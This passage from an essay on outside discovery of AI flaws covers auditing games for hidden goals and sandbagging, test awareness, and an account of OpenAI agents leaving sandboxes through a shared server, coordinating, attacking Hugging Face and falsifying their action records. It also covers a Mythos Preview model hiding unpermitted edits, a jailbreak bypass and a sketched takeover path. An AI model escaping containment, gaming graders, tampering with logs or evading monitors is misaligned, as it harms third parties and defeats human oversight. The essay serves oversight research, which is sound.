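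Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The average success rate across all the tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group of models to 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that testing a tool on only one kind of planted flaw may create false confidence. Models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it were among the easier ones, so the documents used in the 2025 study may have helped its three successful teams.

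### Models that hid their abilities

The UK's AI Security Institute ran a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one could. Developers use tests for dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a model that sandbagged could reach the public with too few.

One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on at least one test. A second team of three or four people had to identify them. It had all five models' weights but could not train the models for the first 160 person-hours. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing a sandbagging model called Cedar and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. The team reported with confidence that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy.

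The team had relied mostly on reading the models' answers and trying different prompts. Harmless oddities, such as switching languages halfway through an answer, made models with no planted goal look suspicious. Probes, which are simple detectors that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, would have led to somewhat better judgments, but they also raised false alarms, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

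The team then received another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct example of a test question brought out Cedar's full ability, and the team now identified it as sandbagging. The team also cleared one of the harmless models but became less suspicious of the other sandbagging model, so its final score was two out of five. Later analysis suggested that the team would probably have caught that model too with time to try the same training on the right test.

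This kind of training restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes also improved harmless models, so it was better at removing hidden underperformance than at proving that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use it whether or not they suspect sandbagging. They also point out that a test with one team and a handful of models cannot establish a reliable detection rate.

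### An easier test, and a harder one

Auditors do much better when a model doesn't try to hide. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to conceal it. Sam Bowman, who plays a similar role in the company's real audits, had two hours to pick them out from a group that also contained two harmless models. He had help from an automated auditor that had run about 2,100 test conversations on the models.

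Bowman classified all five correctly. The automated auditor's reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but its averages and summaries obscured them, and Bowman found them by reading the most suspicious conversations himself. The company's audit can therefore probably catch a model that sabotages openly, as long as a person reads some of the evidence.

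In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a secret loyalty to one politician in a model. Standard methods that only query the model never detected the loyalty unless the auditors already knew which politician it favoured. A check of the training data did turn up suspicious examples.

### How planted goals differ from natural ones

Planted goals may be easier to find than goals that arise by themselves. Researchers usually plant them through brief fine-tuning on a narrow subject, which tends to change a small and recognisable part of the model's internal activity. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that a problem that emerged over the whole course of training would be more diffuse. The auditors in these games also know that somebody may have planted a goal, while an outsider examining a commercial product has no such hint and may stop looking sooner.

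In other ways planted goals may be harder to find. Researchers train these models to hide their goals, which developers have no reason to do to their own products. Taylor and colleagues add that their sandbagging models did not have to work out a plan. A model that decided for itself to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning, as Anthropic's cheating model often did. But it might also adapt to the auditors' efforts, which would make it harder to catch than the models in the game.

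Some of these differences make the games easier than real cases and others make them harder, so nobody can use a success rate from the games to estimate the chance of catching a real case. The games are more useful for comparing methods and kinds of access. In 2025 Marks told VentureBeat that Anthropic could probably catch a hidden objective in every case that arose at the time, but that this might not last. The UK exercise, which he co-authored, gave mixed results later that year.

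### Models that recognise tests

Another difficulty for real audits is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results will not show how it behaves in ordinary use. Treutlein and colleagues list this problem among the things their game left out.

In June 2026 Anthropic described the rate of test awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized", so reading what the model writes will not reveal all of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critical reading of the company's report on Mythos 5.2, discusses a later measurement. Using interpretability tools, Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit conversations that Mythos 5.2 was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for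 Opus 5. The post criticizes Anthropic for saying little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, which leaves readers unsure how far to discount the reassuring results.

The trend extends beyond one company. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

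Outsiders can sometimes measure the effect with query access. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When a line at the start of the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice spent a couple of days on this work, tested a single task, and calls the findings very tentative.

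The same researcher nearly missed a case of concealment that nobody had planted. Fable 5.2 had hardly cheated on most of a larger set of tests. Where the automatic grader did report cheating, the model's account of its work made the report look like a grading error. The researcher looked more closely and found that the account was false, and that the code used different numbers from the ones the model had described.

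Knowing about a test does not always make a model look better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests with how they handled similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose made a large one, and true and false descriptions of that purpose moved the results in opposite directions. A model that guesses the purpose wrongly may therefore look less safe than it is. Outsiders would struggle to make this comparison because they rarely see how a company's customers use its models.

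Researchers can make tests harder for models to recognise. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor real instructions, tools and code from deployed systems. The realism score of the auditor's conversations rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models cheated about as often as before, so the less realistic tests had apparently not been misleading about how often models cheat.

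The AI Security Institute also built a test that resembles coding work inside an AI company, and the models tested could not reliably tell it from real work. Souly, Kirk and colleagues used it on four leading models in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. That is reassuring, but no one had planted hidden goals in these models, so the testers could not count what they might have missed.

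### Better detectors and "bumpers"

Optimists can answer that detection improves as models do. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had its models read past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse and judge whether ChatGPT was at fault. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for model behaviour in these conversations as in others. In one, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and kept reporting made-up progress while the user waited for hours. In another, it wrote a spreadsheet program that deleted all the user's data.

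More capable judges did better. GPT-5 found more of the real problems with fewer false alarms than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and o3 did better than the even older o1. Sheahan concludes that even o1, then about a year old, had not been good enough. But most of the failures were ordinary and left clear traces in the conversation, and the study did not test whether the judges could recognise a model that was hiding a goal. OpenAI could also use millions of private conversations that outsiders cannot read.

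In Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, Bowman argues more broadly that developers should concentrate on catching and correcting their mistakes, because he expects they will not understand alignment well enough to get it right by theory. They would run perhaps half a dozen largely independent checks during training, including interpretability audits and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. If a check gave a warning, they would look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of fine-tuning and try again. They would keep monitoring the model after release.

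No single check would be reliable enough, but Bowman argues that a model of roughly human ability would find it extremely hard to get past all of them. He cites the 2025 study as evidence that several different methods can reveal a hidden aim. He also says that thorough testing before release might have caught essentially every natural case of misalignment so far. This second argument is weaker, because it covers only misalignment that somebody has noticed. The first argument also calls for caution, because the team in the UK exercise used several methods, received contradictory evidence and trusted the wrong parts of it.

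The plan offers something like second chances inside a company, and outsiders could contribute mainly where the company let them examine or train the model. Bowman acknowledges that these chances may run out, because every time developers retrain a model until the warnings stop, they risk selecting one whose faults their checks miss. He thinks developers with many excellent checks might repeat this thousands of times without much harm, but with only two or three, a handful of attempts could be too many.

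He also limits the proposal to early systems that are about as capable as human experts. He expects its assumptions to start failing once models are much better than people at reasoning about AI safety, and hopes that by then the earlier systems will be doing much of the safety research.

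## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face: a failure studied only afterwards

Auditors in those games could fail without hurting anyone. In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of agents in one of its cybersecurity tests, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. Most ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Outside researchers studied the agents' behaviour in detail only after the attack was over, on terms they had agreed with OpenAI.

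### From one note to an attack

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can break into software. Each task gives an agent a program with a specified weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve secret data called a flag. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was supposed to have no contact with the internet or with other agents. But the sandboxes all fetched software from one internal server, and agents found ways to use the server to leave each other messages and get online.

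Agents had begun doing this in training two months earlier. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report released with it on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file. |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet. One OpenAI team sees some of this activity. |
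| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the agents' message board. They advise that the test need not stop. |
| July 5 | After the server fails, OpenAI takes it offline and starts closing the holes the agents had used. |
| July 7–8 | Tests resume. Agents build a new message board and get online again. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects them and cuts them off. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face tells the public, without knowing whose agents they were. |
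| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data. |
| July 19–20 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads its staff to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public that its models were responsible. |

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on August 10 that OpenAI's staff had failed to notice the agents' behaviour for weeks. The fuller account is worse in one respect, because some staff saw warning signs and the company kept going. The leaders who handled the July 5 failure did not understand that agents had been communicating, although other staff had traced the message board eight days earlier. The leaders patched the known routes out of the sandbox, and the agents found another about a day after the tests resumed.

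Hugging Face was the first to recognise the attack, and it stopped it. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an automated system that uses language models to sort security warnings flagged the break-in. The company closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines and informed the police. It then tried to use leading commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. Its staff instead used GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download.

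From those records, Hugging Face could work out what the attacker had done but not where it came from. The company thought someone was using either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted downloadable one. It learned where the attacker came from only after OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among the agents' files and got in touch.

### Which models took part

The unreleased model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. OpenAI had trained the unreleased model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and only a small number of staff used it. When OpenAI (2026) took responsibility on July 21, it contrasted GPT-5.6 Sol with the "pre-release" model, and two days later NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* described GPT-5.6 Sol as newly released. The public therefore had access to it by then,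 though perhaps only for a short time. The copies in the test lacked the safeguards that customers' copies had.

METR had warned in 2025 that a model could do harm during internal use. In this attack one did, as a result of one of OpenAI's own safety tests.

Outsiders who studied the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have seen little sign of the problem. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise the computers around it during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This is good for customers, but querying the product would have been a poor way to learn how the model behaved inside the company.

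### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI let three researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spend six days at its offices between late July and mid-August. They published their results on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which drew on a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private written reasoning.

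About 1,200 agents had used the board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part.

The investigators also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. This corrected OpenAI's statement in July that they had broken in to steal solutions. The agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task within hours of finding each other. But many had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, and they had read that the scoring program would check how an agent obtained its flag. They then spent most of their effort finding a way to deceive the program. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking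 anyone.

Few of the agents seem to have started with any interest in Hugging Face. An agent stuck on an impossible task would look for help, find the board and take on work from other agents. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the group, sometimes under pressure from agents acting as recruiters. Many joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task.

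OpenAI quotes some agents that called the attack unethical and refused to take part, and one that vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset and ask for access. But Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that investigators found only three to six agents that even briefly considered alerting a human, and none did.

The agents also tried to falsify the record of their own actions. At least 20% of those in the transcripts showed a clear interest in doing so, and about 7% succeeded in places, making it look as if they had run a different command. The cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious trials. The agents said they aimed to fool the automatic scorer, not people, but the investigators relied on the same records.

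### What the investigators could not examine

Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. They looked almost entirely at the period July 7–13. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for fixing them.

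Between July 13 and 19, agents went on to gain full administrator control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to get back in. Only OpenAI has described these events.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from the basic terms of their work. They state that they marked every removal that was important to their conclusions. One of these concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version had over 100. METR took no payment, and the investigators stand by their findings, but they acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions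 about wording and redactions.

The evidence had gaps. The transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and the investigators cannot rule out that they missed subtler falsification. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI had also made off limits to its own researchers. Many transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the team used about $400,000 worth of free computing to have GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, analyse them. It made mistakes that took the investigators some time to catch, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They did not notice it lying, but they are not confident that they would have.

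More time made a large difference. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit with about 285 transcripts, then invited the team back twice and supplied the rest of the transcripts. Cotra later wrote that the team discovered the tampering with records only on its second-to-last day.

### Calls for investigations that companies cannot refuse

Critics objected that OpenAI had chosen its own investigators and set the limits of their work. In an article quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and can demand documents and testimony. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer and now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, rejects the idea that trade secrets justify such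 narrow access. She notes that inspectors already examine nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

METR had asked for much more on July 28, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. It argued in a proposal that companies should track incidents like this and let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they could also see what happens when developers retrain a model without parts of that data. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

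The investigators at OpenAI got most of the transcripts they needed and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They did not get the model or the training data, so they could not establish why the model behaved as it did. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages became more common over a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating. It also suspects that agents learned to contact each other from exercises in which they were supposed to cooperate. This explanation is plausible and fits Anthropic's finding that learning to cheat can lead to other misbehaviour, but no outsider has been able to test it.

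### What OpenAI changed, and what came out later

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It isolated its sandboxes more strictly. It now requires automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with tools. When a severe alert goes off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The Next Web reports that the company accepted a 20% increase in computing to run the new monitoring.

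These measures mostly make it easier to contain agents that misbehave. OpenAI calculates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but it is a test on a known case, and the monitor depends on agents continuing to write down what they are doing. The company is also trying to change the agents' dispositions, which would be closer to a repair if it works. It is rewarding them for stopping when a task is impossible and teaching them to distrust instructions from other agents.

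Later disclosures revealed other incidents. On July 28 OpenAI said that its models had also used exposed passwords or keys on a small number of other services, but that it knew of no other activity as serious as the Hugging Face attack. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked the company whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan says it refused to answer. Fortune (2026) reported this in September, when the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about agents that had taken over a German wiki. European law gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents with their riskiest models, and two days for the worst incidents, but the Commission would not say when it had received the report.

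In the wiki case, the evidence was public. Edits showed agents sharing ways around restrictions and setting up backup pages when moderators deleted their work, and public server logs showed that much of the traffic came from a cloud service that OpenAI uses. The Next Web notes that the case was not discovered through OpenAI's monitoring.

Agents had also been active on Hugging Face well before the attack. OpenAI's technical report describes one that used someone's exposed access key on May 13 to look for a missing file there, and others that used exposed keys on May 26 to set up a program for relaying web requests. The company has no evidence connecting the May 26 activity to the July attack.

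The May cases came before OpenAI's new safeguards, so they are little evidence of whether the changes worked. The company warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

### Was this a second chance?

On the definition used here, the attack was a second chance, because people survived the failure, noticed it and still had ways to correct it. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", made a considerable sacrifice by slowing its own research, and published far more than Platformer believes US law required. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, saw the attack as a reason to work in the open and make AI available to every defender.

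This case is weaker evidence for outside discovery. Hugging Face noticed the agents because they attacked it. While the agents were only exchanging messages on OpenAI's server, nobody outside the company could see them, and the staff who did see something failed to stop it. The outside researchers helped people understand the agents' motives much better, which should help prevent a repeat, but they could not have prevented the first attack.

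Khlaaf thinks talk of rogue AI is misguided. In an interview on the AI Now Institute's website, she says that basic engineering practices "could have perfectly prevented this incident". She also says that attributing intentions to the models lets OpenAI avoid responsibility and makes its products look powerful.

The timeline supports much of this. OpenAI connected untrusted agents to a shared server, did not run its existing monitors on the test and carried on after several warnings. But the agents exploited software flaws that nobody had known about, so "perfectly" may be too strong. With better engineering, OpenAI would still have had models willing to attack another company to get a good score. The problem is also not confined to OpenAI. METR had documented 44 incidents across several leading developers by May, and Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said after the attack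 that no lab had a robust solution.

Cotra draws the most pessimistic lesson. In a personal essay after the investigation, she wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating people had seen six months earlier. She imagines agents setting up a hidden operation inside an AI company, disabling the systems meant to detect it and then recruiting the company's next, more capable models. Eventually they could control the company's research, at a time when governments and armies might depend on its products. She expects leading agents to be able to take the first step within about six months, though she does not predict a takeover by then.

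Her estimate is a judgement, and the agents in July were a long way from carrying out such a plan. They wrote openly about what they were doing, got in each other's way and spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. Cotra agrees that they were not trying hard to hide from people, but she thinks they could easily have hidden if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a scoring program. She doubts that people will get another warning this clear before it is too late, because later groups of agents might hide their actions better and companies might hide the problem without solving it.

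The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has raised a more immediate worry about the days after July 13, which the investigators did not examine. Platformer reports that he thinks the public evidence does not rule out that the agents set up a lasting hidden operation inside OpenAI, or even copied their own weights elsewhere. He doubts either happened, because he thinks the consequences would be obvious by now.

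## Models withheld from the public: what outsiders can test before release

Only a few OpenAI staff could use the model behind most of the July attack, so outsiders had no chance to study it before the attack. Three months earlier, Anthropic had withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was so good at breaking into software. But it gave selected organisations access and invited some outsiders to test the model. If pessimists are right that outside discovery depends on public release, those testers should have found little.

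### Who had access, and when

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company opened an early version of the model to widespread internal use on February 24. Because it was worried about the model's abilities, it first spent 24 hours checking for misalignment, which it had never done before an internal launch.

| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff begin widespread use. |
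| April 7 | Anthropic announces the model and access for about 50 partner organisations. |
| June 2 | Anthropic announces about 150 more partners, in over 15 countries. |
| June 9 | The public gets Claude Fable 5, a comparable model with extra safeguards. |
| June 12 | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 after a US government order. |
| July 1 | Public access returns. |

The partners joined Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing security flaws. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft among them and reports $100 million in usage credits for the project. A fuller list from WaveSpeed, an AI vendor, includes 11 outside partners, none of them a university, and more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity,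 so even an academic at one of them would have broken the terms by testing the model for hidden aims. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions "safety testers" only among the groups the company hoped to add later.

Anthropic also gave the model to a separate set of evaluators, including METR, Epoch AI (a research group), Andon Labs (a testing company) and Eleos AI Research (which studies AI welfare). It describes others only as external partners or government organisations. Some of these unnamed testers may have been academics, but there is no public sign that a university group studied the model before its announcement.

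Fable 5 gave the public a model comparable to Mythos Preview 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff had one. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which is restricted to trusted partners and does modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking tests. Fable 5's safeguards block many cybersecurity requests, including harmless ones, and pass them to a weaker model. Outsiders could therefore study much of Fable 5's ordinary behaviour, but not the abilities that had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview.

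### What the invited testers found

The most detailed outside tests are in the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles; before April 2025, no model could solve any. It was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model could break into a well-defended one.

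Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined these results with others from about fifteen benchmarks. It estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in exploiting known flaws (plausible range 3 to 13 months). The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level, but spending on the search had also risen sharply. In curl, a widely used program already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

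Epoch AI also noticed that some testers had used an early version of the model that was much weaker than the one partners received in April. The early version looked about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which led some people to think Anthropic was exaggerating. In the AI Security Institute's first report, the early version failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment, but the April version later completed it in three of ten attempts. Anyone who tests a model before release may be testing a version that its developer is still improving.

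Some outside tests examined how the model tends to behave. In one, testers started the model partway through a task in which it appeared to have already begun sabotaging its own safeguards, and it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue. When Andon Labs told early versions to pursue a single goal in a competitive setting, they acted more aggressively than Claude Opus 4.6, the previous leading model. These behaviors are closer to what pessimists fear than a talent for hacking is, and outsiders found them without a public release.

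### What outsiders could not see or check

Anthropic found the worst behaviour while testing and using early versions itself. In one test, a simulated user asked the model to escape from a restricted computer and contact a researcher. The model did so, then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. Another time, it edited files it had no permission to change and made sure the edits would not appear in the project's history. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions. Anthropic thinks the model was taking reckless shortcuts on its tasks, not pursuing a hidden goal, and changed the training in response.

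Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky these versions were when it gave them to its staff. Its automated audits could not imitate long working sessions on networked computers, where most of the trouble occurred. Outside testers would have had the same problem. Attempts to cover up a forbidden action occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, so someone who watched 10,000 typical interactions would have had less than a one in ten chance of seeing one. Testers can improve those odds by designing situations likely to trigger this behavior, but they need to know what triggers it.

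This supports a narrower version of the pessimists' point. Finding these failures took extensive real use, though not by the public. Anthropic took the risk on its own systems, and outsiders know about most of the incidents only because it chose to describe them.

Some of Anthropic's other claims are also hard to check. The model was further ahead of its predecessors than the company's past progress would have predicted, and Anthropic attributes this to advances by human researchers, not to AI speeding up its research. The company based this conclusion on interviews with the staff involved, evidence it says it is "least able to substantiate publicly" because the details are sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information, but other readers have to trust the reviewers and the company. Similarly, Epoch AI could not confirm how XBOW, a security company with access to the model, had run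 the tests behind one set of hacking results.

Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who complained that "you can't evaluate it yourself". That was fair in April, but outsiders could later check some of the central claims about hacking. Independent firms assessed 1,752 of the flaws the model had reported and confirmed 90.6% of them, which was possible because verifying a software flaw doesn't require access to the AI that found it. An explanation of why a model misbehaved is much harder to verify without the model and its training data.

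### The lag before others can study a similar model

That confirmation rate comes from *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a November survey of AI systems that find, confirm and fix flaws in real software. The researchers, from a US government standards agency and two universities, recorded whether each system was available only to its developer, to selected partners, to any customer, or as a download. They then measured how long it took for access to widen.

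Five months after the first system found flaws without human help, a publicly available system matched it, and one using a downloadable model did so after about ten months. For finding flaws as accurately as a human expert, the delays were about 9 and 14 months. These figures are upper limits, because they depend on when somebody first documented a success, and the models themselves seem to spread faster. On twelve security benchmarks, downloadable models match the scores of closed ones after about eight months.

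Mythos Preview had an even shorter lead on one important skill. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, came out in August, four months after Glasswing's partners got access. In Anthropic's own comparison, GLM 5.3 built complete attacks on browser software in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic had expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. But by early November, only systems limited to selected partners had shown expert accuracy in code that specialists had already searched for years.

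An academic who needs weights can therefore study abilities like those of the restricted models, but only several months later. By the time the work is published, the leading companies may have moved on to another generation of models. Open-weight models also catch up only in ability. GLM 5.3 was trained differently from Claude, so studying it may reveal a general weakness or improve a detection method, but it cannot show whether Claude has a hidden aim. Waiting will not give outsiders the kind of access that helped three teams find the goal planted in an earlier Claude model, because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights to itself.

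### Why both release and restriction have costs

When a company releases a model, people it would not have thought to invite can examine it. Lbath and colleagues' count of those who find software flaws suggests how many there might be. Public records credited 10,326 different finders in 2026, up from 3,987 in 2025, and 70% of the credits went to people or groups who had never been credited before. The researchers think increasingly capable public AI systems, which criminals can also use, made this work accessible to newcomers. The flaws were in ordinary software, not AI models, but a list of established experts would have left out most of these people.

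Restricting a model gives defenders time to fix flaws, and the developer Willison (2026) accepted the restriction for that reason in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Defenders have to use that time, but by November outside maintainers had fixed about 25% of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them after a security firm's review, and only 5% of those it sent directly. Lbath and colleagues conclude that restricting leading models delays the spread of these abilities "by months only".

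Fable 5 shows that the choice can be awkward even after careful testing. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours before launch trying to get around the model's safeguards, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. Three days after launch, the government barred foreign nationals from using the model because it had learned that Amazon researchers had found a narrower bypass. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

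Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same software flaws and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one working attack. Anthropic still added a filter, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The filter is a patch, and Anthropic expects people to find other jailbreaks. Because the company had not released the weights, it could at least withdraw the model while it worked on the problem.

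### Moving outside study ahead of release

Optimists can answer that outsiders don't need to wait for release if developers give them access earlier. Mythos Preview shows that this can work, but before release, usually fewer people examine the model, they have less time, and the company or government has more control.

| Form of outside study | People | Time | Independence and publication | Status |
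|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic work after release | Anyone with access and funding | No fixed limit | Researchers choose their questions and publish freely, though terms of service may deter some | Established practice |
| Invited evaluators | A few chosen organisations | Set by agreement, often short | The developer chooses them and may limit what they publish | Voluntary practice |
| Government institutes | Specialist staff | Up to 30 days under the US plan | Independent of the company, but some work is secret | Voluntary in the US |
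| Evaluators inside laboratories | Would depend on the law | Could be continuous | Would depend on who appoints them and what they may publish | Proposal |

The time testers have may matter as much as the number of testers. Anthropic reports that one outside test of Mythos Preview's research ability was "severely time constrained", so the result probably understated what the model could do. The investigators who visited OpenAI had days, whereas outsiders took months to discover that ChatGPT could recite its training text and years to exploit KataGo's weakness with rings. Professional testers might have been quicker, since few people were looking for those flaws, but a few weeks is still a short time to find a failure nobody has imagined.

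Government institutes are more independent and can test successive models. In the US, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, describes voluntary agreements under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release. The center focuses on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, so it may not look hard for misalignment. An executive order of June 2 asked officials to design a voluntary system giving the government up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order also sets up secret tests of hacking ability and does not authorise mandatory licensing. The government can use compulsory powers, as it did with Fable 5, but the order in that case restricted access to a model and did not give researchers a right to examine models.

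Developers have proposed going further. The Decoder reports that OpenAI called in June for mandatory government testing of the most powerful models before release, along with independent audits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed a law that would require outside testing and put evaluators inside the leading laboratories. He also wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

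Of these ideas, putting evaluators inside laboratories would help most during the weeks when only a company's staff can otherwise use a model. Such evaluators might have seen the Mythos Preview incidents as they happened, and a waiting period could give them time to investigate. But they would be a small group, and they would add little to public knowledge if the company could decide what they published.

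None of this is law yet. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that US AI legislation has largely stalled but may have a better chance when Democrats take control of Congress in January. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

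## What the cases show about a dangerous system

The table compares the seven cases. "Harm" means damage done before anyone outside the developer found the flaw. The last column covers anything the system hid, deliberately or not.

| Case | From release to discovery | Access that exposed the flaw | Harm before discovery | Patch or repair | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face analysis | Unknown; already on sale when the first audit began | Queries | Wrong labels; the audits traced no injuries | Retraining that looks like a repair, least complete at IBM | None |
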